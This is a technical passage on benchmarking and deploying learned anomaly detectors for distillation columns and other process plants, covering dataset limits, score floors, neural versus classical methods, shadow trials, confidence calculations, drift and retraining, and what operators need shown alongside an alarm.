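The researchers partly closed a valve to imitate a clogged feed line. They also overheated the reboiler by raising the temperature of its heating oil by 10 °C, switched the heating off, and loosened the tubing to a level sensor. Other anomalies, including crashes of the control software, were unplanned. The choice of faults is realistic. Muraleedharan and colleagues cite a survey of five decades of column malfunctions that ranks plugging and coking first, followed by reboiler level problems and internal damage.

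Measurements in this plant vary even during normal operation, and a detector has to learn to ignore that variation. The feed pump has no flow control, so the feed rate drifts a little. The reboiler level controllers make the bottoms flow oscillate, and the weighing scales produce spikes.

| Data | Steady or total running time | Reading every | Anomalies | Start-ups and shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
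| Batch column | 119 runs of 1 to 8 hours | 1 s | 71 confirmed | Included |
| Mini-plant, water | 520 hours in 12 runs | 30 s | In 8 runs | Removed |
| Mini-plant, butanol and water | 80 hours in 9 runs | 30 s | In 6 runs | Removed |
| Mini-plant, fuel additive | 30 hours in 7 runs | 30 s | In 3 runs | Removed |

The batch data take up 85.8 gigabytes because Arweiler and colleagues included images, sound and online composition measurements. The whole continuous dataset, published as *Steady state time series data from a continuous distillation plant* (2025), is a 3.6-megabyte file.

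The third source is the only one from industry. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) combines data from laboratory and pilot plants with labelled data from a running BASF process. Wagner and colleagues call it the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection, and TuLAUT's *NoBOOM* page links to the data and code. They could not share every detail of the BASF process, and Werner and colleagues note that the BASF data come with substantially less description and annotation than the university data. A researcher can therefore measure whether a detector flags the labelled periods, but has little basis for judging whether a label is right, how urgent the fault was or what an operator should have done.

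### The 2026 benchmark

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods, 26 neural and four classical, on the three mini-plant systems. They tuned each method on parts of the training data, allowed it at most 24 hours of computing time, and then scored the test data with the best settings. The simulator results from the same study, described in the previous section, serve as the comparison.

The average F1 score across all methods fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the mini-plant, and the average AUPRC fell from 0.906 to 0.361. The highest F1 score on any of the three systems was 0.718 and the highest AUPRC was 0.597, both for the fuel additive.

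The ranking of the methods also changed, so the best method on the simulator was not always the best on a real plant. According to the supplement by Hartung and colleagues, the LSTM variational autoencoder that ranked first on the simulator also ranked first on the fuel additive, but 13th on water and 23rd on butanol. A forecasting network, LSTM-2S2-P, ranked first on both butanol and water but 28th on both the simulator and the additive.

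GenAD, a reconstruction network, had the highest AUPRC on the additive but the second-lowest F1 score, 0.331. It ranked the readings better than any other method, so its threshold must have been in the wrong place, an error that AUPRC does not detect.

### Why the scores fall

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. Real faults develop gradually, feedback control hides their effect on the controlled variables, and sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. All three would make detection harder, but the benchmark cannot show how much each contributes, because the mini-plant and the simulator differ in all of these ways at once.

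The effect of noise is the easiest to estimate. In the previous section's example, a fault shifted a reading by five standard deviations at the simulator's noise level but by only half a standard deviation at 1% noise. Making the smaller shift equally clear requires averaging 100 independent readings. At one reading every 30 seconds, that takes 50 minutes, about as long as many distillation faults take to develop.

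The evidence on gradual faults is less clear. Hartung and colleagues describe the additive faults as the most gradual, with time constants of 30 to 60 minutes, compared with 10 to 30 minutes for butanol. Yet the additive faults have the highest average F1 score, at 0.629, compared with 0.538 for butanol and 0.428 for water. This suggests that slowness is not the main difficulty.

Control hides faults in the mini-plant, but probably less than in a production plant. The mini-plant's reboiler level controllers are proportional, meaning that they correct in proportion to the current deviation. They can sustain a correction only while some deviation remains, so a lasting fault leaves a trace in the level. Most industrial controllers also add up past deviations and keep moving the valve until no deviation is left. If masking lowers the scores in the mini-plant, it may lower them further in a full-scale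 column.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

A large part of the drop would have occurred even if the detectors had learned nothing, because the mini-plant's test data contain fewer anomalies than the simulator's. A detector that assigns scores at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of anomalous readings, and the previous section gave the F1 score for flagging everything. These values can serve as a floor:

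| Test data | Anomalous share | F1, flagging everything | F1, average method | AUPRC, random scores | AUPRC, average method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.25 | 0.216 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.582 | 0.538 | 0.41 | 0.376 |
| Fuel additive | 36% | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.36 | 0.491 |
| Average of the three | 34% | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.34 | 0.361 |

On butanol, the average method scores below both floors. Only 8 of the 30 methods exceed the F1 floor of 0.582, and only one, a classical baseline listed as WMD-AD, exceeds the AUPRC floor of 0.41. On water, 9 methods have an AUPRC above 0.25. The additive is the only system on which all 30 methods rank readings better than chance.

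If the simulator's test data are the standard runs with faults from hour 8, 83% of their readings are anomalous. Flagging every reading would then give an F1 of about 0.91, and scoring readings at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.83. From simulator to mini-plant, these baselines fall by about 0.4 and 0.5, while the average F1 and AUPRC that Hartung and colleagues report fall by 0.33 and 0.55.

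Detection did get worse, though. One way to correct for the floor is to ask how much of the distance between random and perfect ranking the average method covers:

(AUPRC − random AUPRC) / (1 − random AUPRC)

On the simulator this is (0.906 − 0.83) / 0.17, or about 45%. On the mini-plant it is (0.361 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 3%. By this measure, the average method learned something useful from the simulator and almost nothing from the mini-plant, which the fall from 0.906 to 0.361 does not show.

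These floors are approximate and probably too high. Hartung and colleagues use overlap-based scores, which drop when one flagged period covers several anomalies or several flagged periods cover one. Flagging a whole run that contains three faults would score less than the formula gives, and so would random flags, which break an anomaly into many pieces. Some methods that appear to be at chance may therefore be slightly above it. Running a random scorer and an always-on alarm through the same software would show the true floors.

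### Labels and training data

Hartung and colleagues rule out labelling errors as an explanation, arguing that they know when each anomaly began and ended. That holds for the faults they induced, but Muraleedharan and colleagues found the naturally occurring ones by looking through the recorded data and applying thresholds based on thermodynamics and the operator's experience. A person looking for unusual readings can miss a slow fault that stays within the usual range, which is the kind a learned detector is supposed to find. If a detector found a fault that had been missed this way, the benchmark would count the detection as a false alarm.

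The labels for the induced faults distinguish the blind phase, when no sensor shows the fault yet, from the visible phase and the recovery. If the benchmark counts all three as anomalous, every detector loses points for missing faults during the blind phase. Hartung and colleagues do not state how they treated the phases.

The training data may matter more. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies, but Hartung and colleagues report that 20% of the training data was anomalous for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for the additive. If the second description is right, the detectors learned to treat many faults as normal operation. This would fit the results, since the average method clearly beats chance only on the additive, which has the cleanest training data. Three systems are too few to prove the connection, however, and the additive differs from the others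 in many ways.

An earlier test on the same column suggests the same. Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, trained 22 neural methods on five runs without anomalies and tested them on water runs. The best, a hybrid method called MTAD-GAT, had an F1 score of 0.911 and an AUPRC of 0.944. In the 2026 benchmark, the same method scored 0.478 and 0.298 on water. Many of the weaker methods scored higher in 2026. A convolutional autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.139 in 2024, and a version of it scored 0.435 in 2026. The two tests used different selections of runs, different tuning and different metrics, so clean training data can explain only part of the difference.

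MTAD-GAT thus has one excellent and one poor published result for detecting faults in a water column, both from largely the same research group. In the 2024 test, an untrained network also had a higher F1 score than eight of the trained ones. A plant should expect a published score to change as much as MTAD-GAT's did when its engineers repeat the test on their own data.

### Neural or classical detectors

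Hartung and colleagues conclude from F1 scores that neural methods consistently outperform classical ones on real data. Over the three systems, the best neural method averages 0.624 and the best classical one 0.562.

However, they did not calculate the two averages in the same way. The neural average uses the best neural method on each system, which is LSTM-2S2-P on two of them and the LSTM variational autoencoder on the third. The classical average uses WMD-AD on all three, although PCA scored higher on water (0.463 against 0.433). Using the best classical method on each system raises the classical average from 0.562 to 0.572. If each side uses a single method, LSTM-2S2-P averages 0.590 and WMD-AD 0.562, so the neural lead shrinks from 0.062 to 0.028.

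Some of the remaining lead comes from having more entrants. The best of 26 networks will usually beat the best of four classical methods even if the two groups are equally good. On butanol, the networks' F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.034, leaving out two networks with very low scores. If the classical methods came from the same normal distribution as the other 24, the best of the 24 would beat the best of the four by about 0.03 on average. The actual difference is 0.036.

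Averages over whole families do not depend on the number of entrants in this way:

| Family | Methods | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 4 | 0.564 | 0.364 |
| Variational autoencoders | 6 | 0.550 | 0.355 |
| Forecasting | 5 | 0.549 | 0.348 |
| Classical | 4 | 0.548 | 0.384 |
| Generative adversarial | 3 | 0.534 | 0.359 |
| Reconstruction | 8 | 0.482 | 0.362 |

As a group, the classical methods rank first on AUPRC and fourth on F1 score, where they are 0.016 behind the leaders. Two networks lower the reconstruction family's average F1 score, which is 0.549 without them, the same as most of the other families. Seven of the 26 networks have a higher average F1 score than WMD-AD, but none has a higher average AUPRC, although MTAD-GAT equals it at 0.405.

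When a few methods in a family are excellent and many are poor, the family's average can understate what a plant would get by installing a good one. But the plant has to know in advance which method is good, and the best network on one system was often mediocre on the next. WMD-AD was the best or second-best classical method on AUPRC for butanol and the additive, and trying it takes far less computing and tuning than trying a network.

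Hartung and colleagues also argue that neural methods have room to improve, while the classical ones have largely reached their limit. They may well be right. The additive record is only 30 hours long, and the runs without anomalies are a fraction of that. Networks with many parameters generally need much more data, and a plant's historian may hold years of it. No public data set is long enough to test whether long records would give neural detectors a clear lead.

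### A test at a fixed alarm budget

Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with the same kinds of artificial disturbance in both. Four detectors were classical, two were neural (an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster), and the rest looked for broken dependencies or changed causal relations between sensors. Blakely measured the share of disturbed readings each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day, instead of using F1 scores.

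The table gives the share of disturbed readings flagged by the best detector of each family, for moderate disturbances:

| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
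| Related sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Replayed old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over these seven disturbances, the neural average falls from 0.49 on the simulator to 0.04 on the real loop. The classical average falls from 0.86 to 0.72, and all of that drop comes from the oscillating flow. Blakely tested two more disturbances on the real loop only. The classical detectors caught both completely, while the neural ones flagged at most 12% of the readings.

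A detector that flags only a small share of the readings during a disturbance may still reveal it. If it flags 2% of the 120 readings in an hour-long disturbance, it raises two or three flags, compared with about one every eight hours in normal operation. An operator who looked at every flag might notice the disturbance. If an alarm required three flags in a row, the disturbance would almost certainly not trigger one.

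A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms in this test but caught very little. For the typical disturbance, it flagged no readings at the three milder severity levels and 11% at the most severe. This supports using multivariate detectors in general, since the classical ones found most disturbances that stayed within every sensor's limits.

The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the loop better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, the rank correlation between simulator and loop was 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. However, about 22% of detector pairs swapped places, and the statistical evidence is weaker if only the moderate disturbances are counted, so Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. The ranking changed more between disturbances on the same equipment than between the simulator and the loop. This may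 explain why the rankings of Hartung and colleagues shifted so much, since each of their systems had its own faults.

The neural detectors were also less repeatable. PCA and T² gave the same results each time Blakely retrained them, but the autoencoder's AUROC varied with the random seed, by 0.04 on average and by more than 0.12 in the worst case. A plant that retrains such a network would have to test it again each time. The networks scored data about as quickly as the classical methods did, so speed is no reason to avoid them.

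### The limits of the sodium loop results

Blakely warns against concluding that statistical methods perform best in general. The loop has temperatures, pressures, flows and valves like a chemical plant, but no reactions and no product composition. It also differs from the simulator in ways other than being real, so the comparison cannot show which difference lowered the scores.

Of the 2,796 segments of the record that Blakely classified, 96.4% were steady and 3.4% were in transition, with no start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Steady operation favours PCA because a single set of linear relations describes it well. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in a plant that often changes product or load, where a detector has to learn several patterns of normal operation. This is reasonable, but it cannot be tested on the loop's record.

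The method has two weaknesses described earlier: no controller responded to the artificial disturbances, and Blakely set the thresholds on training data. The evaluation period also lay within the training data. Networks fit their training data more closely than PCA does, so this overlap should, if anything, have made the neural detectors look better than they would on new data.

Some choices worked against the networks. Each detector ran with one configuration, and Blakely never tuned the neural settings. Hartung and colleagues gave each method up to a day of tuning, and their networks roughly matched the classical methods instead of falling far behind. The LSTM also produces only about one score per 20 readings, so its results rest on fewer measurements than those of a detector that scores every reading. The table also compares the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural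 ones, which favours the classical side. The 2026 benchmark had the same kind of imbalance in favour of the neural side.

Together, the two studies support starting with PCA and T² at a plant that runs steadily, and installing a network only if it catches more faults on the plant's own records at the plant's own alarm budget. Neither study offers much guidance for a plant that changes products every few days.

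### What a rate-of-change score cannot see

One of Blakely's four classical detectors is the change-point detector that, as an earlier section mentioned, misses constant offsets and frozen sensors. It scores how fast a reading changes, how fast that rate changes, and how much the reading has varied recently. The blind spots follow from how these scores are calculated, so any similar design has them too.

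Take a thermometer in the methanol column that reads 80.0, 80.1 and 79.9 °C. The differences between successive readings are +0.1 and −0.2. If the thermometer develops a constant error of 2 °C, it reads 82.0, 82.1 and 81.9, and the differences are still +0.1 and −0.2. In general, for a constant error b,

(x₂ + b) − (x₁ + b) = x₂ − x₁

so b drops out, whatever its size. Only the first faulty reading looks different, because it is the only one that follows a healthy one. The detector has one chance to notice, and if it misses that, an error of 20 °C is as invisible as one of 2 °C.

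The detector does even worse on a frozen sensor. If the thermometer sticks at 80.0 °C, every difference and the recent variation are zero. A working thermometer always has a little noise, so the detector gives the frozen one a lower anomaly score. Its AUROC on frozen sensors was about 0.44, only slightly worse than chance, probably because the other sensors on the loop kept varying and contributed to the combined score.

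The same detector had a perfect AUROC on four other disturbances, so an engineer who looked only at its average would not suspect the gap. Many control systems already check for readings that stay suspiciously constant, and this check catches frozen sensors, which the rate-of-change score ranks as safest. For a constant offset, the plant needs a detector that compares levels, such as PCA or T².

The frozen-sensor results also show why the alarm budget matters. The autoencoder, which compares levels, had a high AUROC of 0.965 on this disturbance. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the affected readings. Most disturbed readings scored higher than most normal ones but lower than the top 0.1% of normal scores, which set the threshold.

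### What no public study has tested

No public study has tested a learned detector on months of continuous data from a full-scale plant, including start-ups, shutdowns and labelled faults.

The longest record, the water runs, totals 520 hours in 12 pieces of about 43 hours each. That is too short to show how a detector performs when a heat exchanger fouls, a controller is retuned, or cooling water warms from spring to summer, and too short to measure the false-alarm rates that control rooms want. The three mini-plant records together contain 75,600 readings. A detector that exactly met a limit of one false alarm a week would flag about four of them, and a detector with twice the permitted rate could easily produce the same count by chance.

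Muraleedharan and colleagues removed start-ups and shutdowns from their data. The butanol system took up to 3 hours to become steady and the additive system 4 to 5, in experiments that typically lasted about 10 hours, so the published data omit a substantial part of each run. Incidents happen more often in that part, as earlier sections described. Arweiler and colleagues kept start-ups and shutdowns in their batch data but introduced faults only during the operating phase in between. Their data can therefore be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms while a small column heats up, but not to test whether it would detect an overfilled column during a start-up, like the one at Texas City.

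The small size of the equipment also matters. A two-litre vessel responds to a change in heating within minutes and is connected to few other units. A production column holds tonnes of liquid, shares steam and cooling water with neighbouring units, and has model predictive control that moves several valves at once. Hartung and colleagues caution that their results may not represent large plants, which differ in design, control, sensor quality and operating conditions.

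More labelled industrial data will be slow to appear. Werner and colleagues point out that plants are built to avoid anomalies and that the records of the few that occur are often incomplete. Companies also treat process data as confidential. Muraleedharan and colleagues note that companies often remove the names of sensors and chemicals before sharing a record. Without those names, an outsider lacks the information needed to understand an alarm.

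A company that wants to know how a detector would perform on its own column therefore has to test the detector itself. Its historian holds years of data, including every start-up, and its staff remember some of the faults. But it usually has no list of when those faults began. Maintenance orders show when somebody replaced a thermometer or cleaned a condenser, but the drift or fouling started at some unrecorded time before that, and the detection delay is measured from that earlier time.

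## Trial operation and upkeep in a live plant

A company can try out a detector on its own column in three stages. It runs the detector on recorded data, then runs it on live data without showing anyone the output, and then shows the warnings to operators. The detector still needs upkeep after the trial, because its record of normal operation stays fixed as the plant changes.

### Replaying the historian

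In a replay, engineers feed the historian's record to the detector in time order, using only data that had arrived by each moment. For example, they train it on January to August, set the threshold on September and count the alarms in October. Splitting the same record at random makes the test too easy, because a training reading from 10:00 nearly reveals the test reading from 10:05. If the laboratory result for a sample taken at 8:00 came back at 14:00 and the historian filed it under 8:00, a careless replay gives the detector that result six hours early.

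Silvestri, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Anomaly Detection in Crude Oil Stabilization*, replayed 13 months of data from a column that the oil company Eni runs. The column strips dissolved gas out of crude oil, and the temperature at its base should stay between 140 and 180 °C. A colder base leaves too much gas in the oil, and a hotter one wastes energy. The program warns operators when the temperature is about to leave this range. Unlike most detectors in earlier sections, it learns from labelled examples of past excursions, so it looks for one known problem. The researchers split the record into four overlapping ten-month slices, each with eight months for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing. The test months ran from July to October 2019, so the program was not tested in winter or spring.

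The program missed almost no excursions and gave about 4 false alarms in 10 days. Some details of the test make this result look better than it is. Silvestri and colleagues left out readings from 175 to 180 °C, where it is hardest to tell an excursion from a near miss. They also describe the split into training and test data as sequential in one place and random in another. An alarm had to come only 5 minutes before an excursion, the minimum time that Bridges allows an operator in the control room. The temperature typically changes by about 10 °C in an hour, or less than 1 °C in 5 minutes, so a simple alarm set at 179 °C might often have given as much warning, though probably with more false alarms.

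The alarm counts are also hard to interpret. One network ranked readings only slightly better than chance and the other ranked them almost perfectly, yet the first network's alarms were nearly as good. Silvestri and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics are unreliable for their problem. Their counting method may contribute to this mismatch, because it merges predictions that are close in time into one alarm. An alarm that stays on for six hours could count once and still catch every excursion in those hours. A replay should therefore report the time spent in alarm as well as the number of alarms.

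Replay also depends on knowing when past faults began. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) describes a 2-megawatt natural gas compressor whose damage was discovered only after its vibration had been high for a couple of weeks. If engineers dated the fault from its discovery, they would count correct warnings from those weeks as false alarms.

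Even plant operators may struggle to identify anomalies in old data, according to Fáber, Mojto and colleagues (2024) in *From Data to Alarms*. They worked with the Slovak refiner Slovnaft on an isobutane measurement taken every 15 minutes. They made their own labels with a moving average that used readings from before and after each point, which marked 306 of 15,907 readings as outliers. The best filter that used only past readings found 125 of the 306, or 41%, and wrongly flagged 1,011 normal readings, about 6 a day. The two filters are similar, so the 41% mostly measures how well they agree, and a slow drift that both follow would not be counted.

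### Shadow running

Shadow running tests whether readings arrive on time, what happens when a transmitter is out for repair, and whether live signals resemble the historian's compressed records, none of which a replay tests. It also gives a false-alarm count on data that nobody had seen when choosing the threshold.

Suppose the alarm budget is one false alarm a week. If false alarms arrived independently at exactly that rate, the chance of three weeks without one would be only 5% (e⁻³). Three weeks without a false alarm therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a week. If one false alarm occurs, the trial has to last nearly five weeks to support the same claim. The claim applies only to the weather, feed and products during the trial.

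*Artificial intelligence for refinery flow transmitters* (Chakrabarti, Shukla and Mallhi, 2025) describes how the Indian refiner Reliance Industries went from replay to live use. The transmitters sense a pressure difference through two thin tubes, called impulse lines, which particles or corrosion can slowly plug. At one plant, a line plugged on one of a gas compressor's two transmitters, and that transmitter's reading fell to zero. The control system averaged the two readings, so the calculated flow dropped, the compressor tripped and the plant shut down.

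Reliance trained an autoencoder on normal readings from the redundant transmitters, then ran it on recorded data from the period around the fault. The score rose above its threshold up to 14 days before the fault became extreme. The score climbed again after staff cleaned the line, and a second cleaning brought it down. The engineers credit the detector with averting another trip, but they describe this episode as offline validation, so the detector may have had no part in the decision to clean.

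The live version runs every 30 minutes. A month after it started, a different compressor tripped, and the flow through the monitored compressor dropped sharply. The score correctly stayed below the threshold, since both transmitters were working. This event is better evidence than a hand-picked one because nobody chose it for the test. The article in Refining India (2025) concludes from it that normal disturbances cause no false alerts, but one event cannot support that.

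### Advice to operators

Once operators see the warnings, the company can measure how many they check, how long a check takes and what they find. But acting on a warning removes some of the evidence of whether it was correct. For example, if an operator cleans a line because of an alarm, the company can't tell whether the line would have plugged.

*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) describes an alarm at a nuclear plant that may have been wrongly counted as false. Most of the tested detectors raised it on a day in 2007 when river flow and tide favoured clogging. No emergency shutdown followed, but staff may have prevented one by acting early. Two other shared false alarms coincided with planned reactor shutdowns, which a detector could ignore if it received the maintenance schedule.

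Missed faults are harder to count, because people who trust a detector may look less carefully. Mitsubishi Chemical dealt with this by keeping its usual inspection patrols alongside a program that judges pipe corrosion from photographs, according to the Japanese Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). When a patrol finds corrosion that the program rated as harmless, the plant has a record of the miss.

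### How many faults are enough

If a detector catches a share p of faults, and the faults are independent, the chance that it catches n in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.9, this is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. A detector that catches no more than 90% of faults would therefore catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. Claiming with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of faults thus requires 29 faults with no misses, 46 with one miss, or 61 with two.

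| Faults caught without a miss | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | at least 95% |

The test is also hard to pass, because a detector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 faults in a row.

Few plants see 29 faults of one kind. Slides from the software supplier Seeq (2024) describe a distillation tower that fouls every 18 to 24 months. Its history contained five fouling events, and at that rate collecting 29 would take 44 to 58 years. A plant could reach 29 sooner by counting different kinds of fault together, but catching 25 pump failures is little evidence that a detector will catch fouling. Faults accumulate faster where a plant has many identical devices, though most columns are not duplicated. Reliance has installed its detector on more than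 50 compressor flow transmitters, and if each plugged once a year, 29 faults would accumulate in about seven months.

Induced faults can fill part of the gap. Engineers can add an offset to a copy of a live thermometer signal as often as they like without risk, but the controller doesn't react to the copy. On a pilot column they can cause real faults that the controllers respond to, as Arweiler and colleagues did, but a production column with different equipment might not show the same signs. Closing the same valve by the same amount 29 times in one afternoon is closer to testing one fault than 29, so tests should vary the severity, load, product and season.

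A simulator can vary all of these. In *A formula for accelerating autonomous anomaly detection*, Dix, Kloepper and colleagues connected a process simulator to a simulated version of ABB's control system, which can run a real plant's control logic, alarms and safety logic. Controllers can hide a fault, an effect missing from simulations without them. The team trained an autoencoder on normal runs of a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. Its anomaly score crossed the threshold when they simulated a valve leak and fell back when they removed the leak. They report no detection rate and had not yet tried the method on a simulation of a customer's plant. Catching 29 of 29 simulated leaks would support the 90% claim only for the simulator.

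Simulated and induced faults are most useful for ruling a detector out. One that misses large simulated leaks will hardly find small real ones.

### A written rule for moving on or back

A company should decide before the trial which results would let the detector advance and which would send it back. Otherwise staff can explain away a bad week. The Japanese ministries' summary includes an abnormality detector from the engineering firm Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil, with requirements for missed faults, false alarms, lead time and correct naming of the cause. The summary doesn't give the numerical targets. Operators make the decisions, and separate alarm and shutdown systems stay in place. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, connects such requirements to plants' existing hazard studies and provides templates for recording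 them.

For the methanol column, with a budget of one false alarm a week, a rule might read:

- Replay to shadow running: the detector stays within budget on at least three later months of data and catches the known faults before their deadlines.
- Shadow running to advice: it stays within budget for three live months, including a change of product, and catches every induced fault that the plant has agreed it must catch.
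- Back to shadow running: it raises four or more false alarms in a week, misses a fault it was supposed to catch, or loses a sensor it depends on.
- Back to replay: someone retrains it, retunes a control loop or introduces a feed that the training data don't contain.

The limit of four false alarms a week allows for chance variation. A detector that averages one false alarm a week will raise four or more in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. A limit of two would send it back in about a quarter of all weeks. Some of these steps may also count as plant changes that carry legal duties, which a later section covers.

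### Drift and retraining

Several ordinary changes can make a good detector unreliable, and they call for different responses:

| Change | Effect on the readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Slow shift in valve positions and temperatures | Keep comparing with data from after the last cleaning |
| Ageing catalyst in an upstream reactor | Slow, expected shift in the column's feed | Include the catalyst's age among the inputs |
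| New feedstock | New relations between sensors within hours | Collect new normal data and distrust the score until then |
| Recalibrated sensor | Sudden step in one reading on a known date | Correct the older readings by the same amount |
| Product change | Jump to another operating point | Switch to a model for that product |

Drift that interferes with one program may be what another is designed to detect. Yokogawa, for instance, developed a program that estimates from reactor data whether a catalyst has deteriorated, so that engineers can plan its replacement.

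Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can teach the detector that a slow fault is normal, as refreshing a calibration set can. Suppose the methanol column's reboiler fouls and the controller opens the steam valve by another 0.1 percentage points a day to compensate. The detector raises an alarm when the valve's daily average is 10 points above its average in the training data. With fixed training data, the alarm comes after 100 days. If the plant instead retrains the detector every 30 days on the last 90 days, the training average matches the valve's position 45 days before each retraining. The difference is 4.5 points at each retraining and grows to 7.5 before the next, so it never reaches 10. A valve that started half open would be fully open after 500 days without an alarm.

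Leaving the most recent 60 days out of each retraining raises the difference to between 10.5 and 13.5 points, so the alarm sounds, but the detector then adapts to legitimate changes two months later. A better safeguard is to keep the original detector running beside the retrained one. If only the original raises an alarm, an engineer has to explain why before the new version takes over. The company can also replay a file of past faults through every new version, which must still catch them all.

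Retraining on data from a period when conditions were known to be good is safer than retraining on a fixed schedule. Many of Reliance's records came from partly plugged impulse lines, so its engineers chose training data from a stable period just after staff had flushed the lines, as Refining India describes. They also made sure the data covered different flow rates.

Eni's column is less exposed to this problem. Silvestri and colleagues planned to retrain their program every month, which plant experts considered more than sufficient. The program predicts whether the temperature will leave a range that people have fixed, so retraining cannot make 185 °C count as acceptable.

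### Several products and variable operation

*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* compares one detector trained on all of a plant's operating modes with separate detectors trained on one mode each. It uses the extended Tennessee Eastman simulator in three modes, which make the two liquid products in ratios of 50 to 50, 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. The four detectors are autoencoders with the same design, which compresses 52 variables into 32 numbers. The test covered 28 types of fault.

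| | One pooled autoencoder | One autoencoder per product |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.464 | 0.532 |
| AUROC | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| Unannounced change from mode 1 to mode 5 | Caught 2 of 9 | Caught 9 of 9 |

Separate models helped only a little with ordinary faults. They helped much more when the simulated plant changed product without a signal to the detector, which stood in for an attack or an unintended change. The pooled model had learned both products as normal, so it usually raised no alarm. The paper's abstract presents the pooled model's 22% detection rate as the overall result, but the main text gives 22% as the lowest rate among the transitions.

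The test also shows what can go wrong with separate models. If the scheduling system reports a planned change of product an hour late, that hour's readings are checked against the wrong product's model, and the model that caught all nine changes would raise a false alarm. While the column moves between products, neither model applies. The plant has to either delay the alarms and risk missing a real fault, or collect enough transitions to train a separate model. Blakely trained on all operating conditions in the sodium loop's record for a related reason. A detector trained only on the most common condition flags the rare ones, so it appears to detect any disturbance that occurs during a transition.

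The thresholds in the product study would not suit a control room either. They are set at the 95th percentile of normal errors, so about 5% of normal readings exceed them. With a reading every three minutes, that means about 24 false flags a day. The study did not test its method with ageing catalysts or drifting sensors, and the method needs a correct product label at all times.

Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, studied variable operation on real equipment outside the chemical industry. Their data come from 334 production runs on 118 machines of the same type, with stages that vary in order and length. They trained on normal runs from the first two months of new machines and tested on 46 other runs, 22 of them anomalous. The best autoencoder, which uses convolutions over time, had an average F1 score of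 0.991, compared with 0.12 for an isolation forest.

The gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Krasnikov and colleagues chose each autoencoder's threshold on the labelled test runs, and they call the results a best case. The isolation forest's threshold was evidently not chosen to maximize F1 on those runs, because its score is below the 0.65 that flagging all 46 runs would give. The forest also received only summary statistics of each run, while the autoencoders received the sequences.

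Some of the autoencoders achieved a perfect result on these runs. Even that supports only a detection rate of at least 87% and a false-alarm rate of at most 12% of runs, each with 95% confidence. Selecting new machines was a sensible way to keep worn equipment out of the training data, but the results don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise on a sound machine in its fifth year.

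### What an operator needs with an alarm

*Big Data to Support Operators in Chemical Plants* describes how a control room may show thousands of signals on dozens of screens. An alarm that gives only an anomaly score leaves the operator to search all of them. For the fouled reboiler, a useful alarm might report that the steam valve is 12 points further open than usual for this feed rate and tray temperature, that the difference has grown for nine days, and that 7 of the last 10 alarms of this kind were real. It would also list what to check, starting with the steam flow against the condensate flow and then the steam trap.

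The sensors to name are usually those that contribute most to the score. Engineers should check whether these make sense before operators rely on them. Fáber and colleagues tried several ways to predict isobutane concentration from other variables. One used other concentrations and stream pressures, which are plausible predictors. Another, based on principal components, used compressor discharge, vibrations and ventilation, which the industrial partner rejected as unsuitable.

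It is harder to state how likely an alarm is to be real. A score of 14.2 is not a probability, and a conformal p-value of 0.001 does not mean that an alarm is 99.9% likely to be real. In the earlier example with one fault a month, about half of the flags at that level came from a fault. The record of past alarms of the same kind is a better guide, and the company can start collecting it during shadow running. If the record has only ten alarms, the display should show "7 of 10" instead of "70%" so that operators can see how small the sample is.

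What an operator checks next depends on the suspected cause. Chiyoda's detector is meant to narrow down the area of the plant where a problem lies and to help inexperienced operators tell a process problem from an instrument fault. Its developers sensibly set a required accuracy for identifying the cause, because a wrong diagnosis can send the operator to the wrong equipment. If the detector cannot name a cause reliably, a list of the three sensors furthest from their expected values is less misleading.

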